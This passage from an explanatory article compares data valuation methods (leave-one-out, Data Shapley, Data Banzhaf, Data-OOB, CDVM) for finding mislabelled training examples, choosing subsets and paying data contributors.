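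Gunn's method resembles the one Liaw and colleagues use for prompts, but the removal weights apply to training examples instead of tokens. The second-order terms of the Taylor series include interactions between pairs of examples, and a trillion examples would have far too many pairs to store. Gunn instead trains the model with all the removal weights shifted slightly in a random direction and records how the parameters respond, up to a chosen order. Combining many of these records gives an estimate of the effect of removing any small group of examples. The method works for any output, including one chosen after training. According to Gunn, MAGIC, a 2025 method by Ilyas and Engstrom, computes the first-order effects exactly but requires the output to be chosen in advance.

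The accuracy guarantee again requires stability, and the later terms must shrink quickly. The number of sketches then doesn't depend on the number of examples, but it grows with 1/ε², where ε is the error relative to a bound on those terms. The constants in the proof are large, so guaranteeing ε = 0.1 with 95 percent probability takes about 60,000 sketches, each of which is more work than an ordinary training run.

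Gunn's experiment used only 500. The model was microgpt, a tiny language model trained on a list of names, with a smoother activation function than usual and a modified optimiser. Gunn removed the 18 names that contain an "x" and predicted the model's loss on the name "max". Estimates that included second- and third-order terms were more accurate than the first-order estimate. The experiment doesn't show whether large models are stable enough. The error bound also grows with the number of removed examples, and Shapley values depend on subsets that are missing about half the data on average. The method therefore suits LOO and small groups better than Shapley values.

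### Data Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed scoring training examples by their Shapley values, with v(S) as the test performance of a model trained on S. They argued that a fair score should satisfy the dummy, symmetry and additivity axioms. LOO satisfies all three, contrary to their claim that only the Shapley value does, up to a constant factor. The Shapley value is unique only when efficiency is added as a fourth axiom.

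Truncated Monte Carlo sampling estimates Shapley values by adding training examples in random orders and measuring how much each one changes performance. Once performance is within a set tolerance of the full model's, the analyst stops training on that order and counts the remaining examples' contributions as zero.

The tolerance reflects how much measured performance varies with the choice of test cases. If a model comes within it after 100 of 1,000 examples, each order takes about 100 training runs, all on small datasets, instead of 1,000.

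An example's LOO score is its contribution when added after all the others, and truncation sets such late contributions to zero. Truncated Data Shapley therefore mostly measures what an example adds to a small dataset, where effects are larger and easier to distinguish from noise.

Ghorbani and Zou tested whether low scores could reveal wrong labels. They flipped 600 labels among 3,000 emails and 100 labels in each of two sets of 1,000 images, then inspected the examples from the lowest score upwards. Finding the errors took the fewest inspections with Data Shapley scores in all three tests. LOO did reasonably well for flower images with logistic regression, but it was close to random for the emails with a naive Bayes classifier and for clothing images with a small neural network. The email result is not surprising, because 599 wrong labels remained when any one was removed.

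They also used Data Shapley to improve datasets. In one test, a classifier of skin lesions was trained on 1,155 images found by web search. After they deleted the images with negative values and gave more weight to those with high values, accuracy on expert-labelled photographs rose from 29.6 to 37.8 percent. This shows that the values were useful, but it doesn't show that LOO would have done worse.

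### Data Banzhaf

Training noise also affects Shapley values. Wang and Jia scored 20 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, using five seeds. The LOO and Shapley rankings were almost entirely noise, with average rank correlations between seeds of about 0.001 for LOO and 0.038 for Shapley. The average was about 0.856 for the Banzhaf value, which gives every subset equal weight.

To explain this, they define a safety margin, the smallest total error in v that could reverse the order of two clearly different examples. For ten examples, by their formulas, the Shapley value's margin is 5.8 times LOO's and the Banzhaf value's is 16 times LOO's. An error in just two values of v can reverse a LOO ranking. The Banzhaf value spreads its weight across the values of v as widely as possible, and no other semivalue has a larger margin.

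The Banzhaf margin grows exponentially with the number of examples, but the total error grows just as fast if every training run is off by a similar amount, because the total covers all 2ⁿ subsets. The margin is also calculated for the worst possible pattern of errors, which ordinary training noise is unlikely to produce.

The practical advantage is that every training run can help estimate every score. The analyst trains models on random subsets, each of which includes every example with probability 1/2, and calculates

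Banzhaf(i) ≈ average v of the subsets with i − average v of the subsets without i

Suppose the mislabelled example in the invented case also lowers accuracy by 0.05 points in these subsets, and that accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. After m runs, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 2/√m points. Reducing that to 0.025 points takes 6,400 runs for all 1,000 examples together, compared with 800,000 for LOO.

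### Finding errors

Wang and Jia flipped 10 percent of the labels in 13 datasets, trained neural networks, and flagged the 10 percent of examples with the lowest scores. They measured success by F1, which combines precision and recall. Random flags would have an F1 of about 0.1, and LOO's was between 0.07 and 0.17. The Banzhaf value did better than the Shapley value on eight datasets, worse on four and equally well on one.

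*OpenDataVal* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a separate benchmark, gave a different result. It compared 11 methods, mainly with logistic regression trained on 1,000 examples. Data Shapley was clearly better than random at finding flipped labels, but LOO, influence functions and Data Banzhaf were not. Logistic regression has little training noise, so Data Banzhaf's main advantage mattered less. The benchmark also limited Data Banzhaf to 1,000 trained models, perhaps too few to measure such small effects.

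Data-OOB, which is neither LOO nor a Shapley value, was the best method for finding wrong labels. It trains many models on random samples of the data and scores each example by how well the models that didn't train on it predict its label. With 20 percent of the labels flipped in one physics dataset, its F1 was 0.65, compared with 0.53 for the next best method and 0.29 for random scores.

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains why Shapley values can find bad data. If replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers performance, whatever else is in the training set, then no bad example has a higher Shapley value than a clean one.

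Exact LOO scores also can't rank a bad example above a clean one. If i is bad and j is clean, the assumption covers the set of all the other examples, so v(N without j) can't exceed v(N without i), and LOO(i) can't exceed LOO(j). The theorem therefore doesn't explain why Shapley values do better in experiments. The reason is probably ties and noise. LOO can give both examples zero, while their Shapley values are equal only if the two contribute equally to every set. The evidence supports Data Shapley over LOO for finding wrong labels, but Data-OOB is a better first choice.

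### Choosing a subset

A score that finds bad examples may still be poor at choosing which good ones to keep. Wang and colleagues describe three organisations that hold training data. In the first case, each holds a different third of what the model needs. In the second, the first two organisations hold the same two thirds and the last holds the remaining third. All three have a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases. Buying from the first two gives a performance of 2/3 in both cases, but buying from the first and the last gives 2/3 in the first case and 1 in the second. Without further assumptions about v, comparing two subsets by their Shapley values can be no better than guessing. The researchers extend this result to LOO and the Banzhaf value.

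Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, calculate the loss exactly for a simple model of redundant data. The data consist of r groups, called modes, each with m interchangeable examples. The model needs only one example to learn a mode, and each mode left out of the data adds ρ to the error. If m is at least 2, the model still learns every mode after any one example is removed, so every LOO score is 0. When examples are added in random order, an example lowers the error by ρ only if it is the first from its mode, which has probability 1/m, so every Shapley value is ρ/m.

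Neither score can distinguish any example from another, so choosing the top k amounts to choosing at random. In a large dataset, a random choice covers on average

r × (1 − (1 − 1/r)ᵏ)

modes. With ten modes and ten examples to keep, that is 6.5 modes. A greedy method that always adds an example from an uncovered mode covers all ten, so its error is lower by 3.5ρ.

The experiment used artificial data with ten classes and a greedy method that repeatedly adds the example that best represents what the examples already chosen don't cover. The table shows test accuracy.

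| Examples kept | Random | LOO | Shapley | Greedy coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.419 | 0.249 | 0.390 | 0.490 |
| 10 | 0.601 | 0.263 | 0.615 | 0.895 |
| 20 | 0.821 | 0.364 | 0.757 | 0.928 |
| 50 | 0.897 | 0.464 | 0.924 | 0.942 |

LOO did much worse than random, although the theory predicts that the two would perform equally because all LOO scores would tie at zero. On real samples the scores are not exactly zero, and the small differences between them may favour a few classes.

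When only ten CIFAR-10 photographs were kept, the ten with the highest Shapley values covered an average of 5.3 of the ten classes and gave an accuracy of 43 percent, compared with 54 percent for a random choice. Using the same Shapley values to pick the highest-valued photograph from each class raised accuracy to 68 percent, and greedy coverage reached 78 percent. Coverage doesn't help when the model's representation of the data hides the groups that matter, or when some examples are corrupted and the method ignores quality.

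The result also depends on the modes being equal in size. Suppose nine modes have one example each, a tenth has 91, and the analyst keeps ten examples. LOO and Shapley both rank the nine unique examples first, and any tenth choice comes from the last mode, so both methods cover all ten modes.

*Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) studies pruning, which means deleting the least valuable examples. Its illustration has eight examples in four clusters, and a cluster contributes 1 if at least one of its members is kept.

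| Size of cluster | LOO of each member | Shapley value of each member | Banzhaf value of each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 2 (two such clusters) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An ideal method could delete four examples and keep one from each cluster. Shapley and Banzhaf both delete the whole cluster of three first, because its members split the credit three ways. LOO does better here, but only by luck. If it breaks its ties at random, it has an 11/35 (31 percent) chance of losing a whole cluster within three deletions.

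Better estimates don't fix this. When Brajovic and colleagues pruned CIFAR-10 by Banzhaf value, the results were better than with random pruning until about half the data was gone. After that, pruning by scores estimated from 10,000 models did much worse than random pruning, while pruning by noisier scores from 1,000 models stayed slightly better.

Their alternative, CDVM, estimates the effect of each training example on each test case separately. It then looks for a subset of the required size with a large total effect, but penalises the subset if its effect on any one test case exceeds a cap. The penalty makes CDVM less likely to keep several examples that help with the same test cases. They tested it on six datasets, keeping between 5 and 30 percent of the data. CDVM was the most accurate method in 24 of 36 settings, and in 28 after tuning. With 5 percent of CIFAR-10 kept, its accuracy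 was 43 percent, compared with 33 percent for Banzhaf and 32 percent for random pruning. The comparison did not include LOO or Data Shapley.

They also found that the best small subset isn't always contained in the best larger one. A single ranking always produces nested subsets, so no ranking can be ideal for every size. An analyst who wants a small training set should therefore use a method that evaluates the subset as a whole. LOO and Shapley values are better suited to removing bad examples beforehand.

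### Paying contributors

Shapley values are attractive for payments because a buyer can use them to divide a fixed budget. If two hospitals supply the same records, each gets half, whereas neither gets anything under LOO. But Shapley payments reward copying. If the first hospital submits its records again under another name, it gets two of three equal shares.

Payments would also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the contributors. In *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, Naggita and LaChance (2025) deleted some entries from nine tabular datasets and filled the gaps using 12 standard methods. Changing the method altered the LOO, Shapley and Banzhaf rankings, even for records with no missing entries. In one comparison, Kendall's tau between two sets of Data Shapley rankings was only 0.32. Rare cases could also get lower Shapley values. This happened to the failures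 in a dataset of climate simulations where 91 percent had succeeded, although a model needs examples of failures to predict them. Naggita and LaChance argue that these problems may make such scores unsuitable for setting prices.

Publishing the scores also creates a privacy problem. Fu and colleagues point out that a person's score can reveal that their record was in the training data or that it was unusual. The standard protection is to add enough random noise to hide the effect of any one record, but the payment is supposed to be based on that effect.

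The fairness of Shapley payments depends on the axioms, and no accuracy test can establish it. The experiments show that the amounts can change with the random seed and with how the buyer prepares the data. Ghorbani and Zou did not propose paying people exactly the value Data Shapley assigns to their data.
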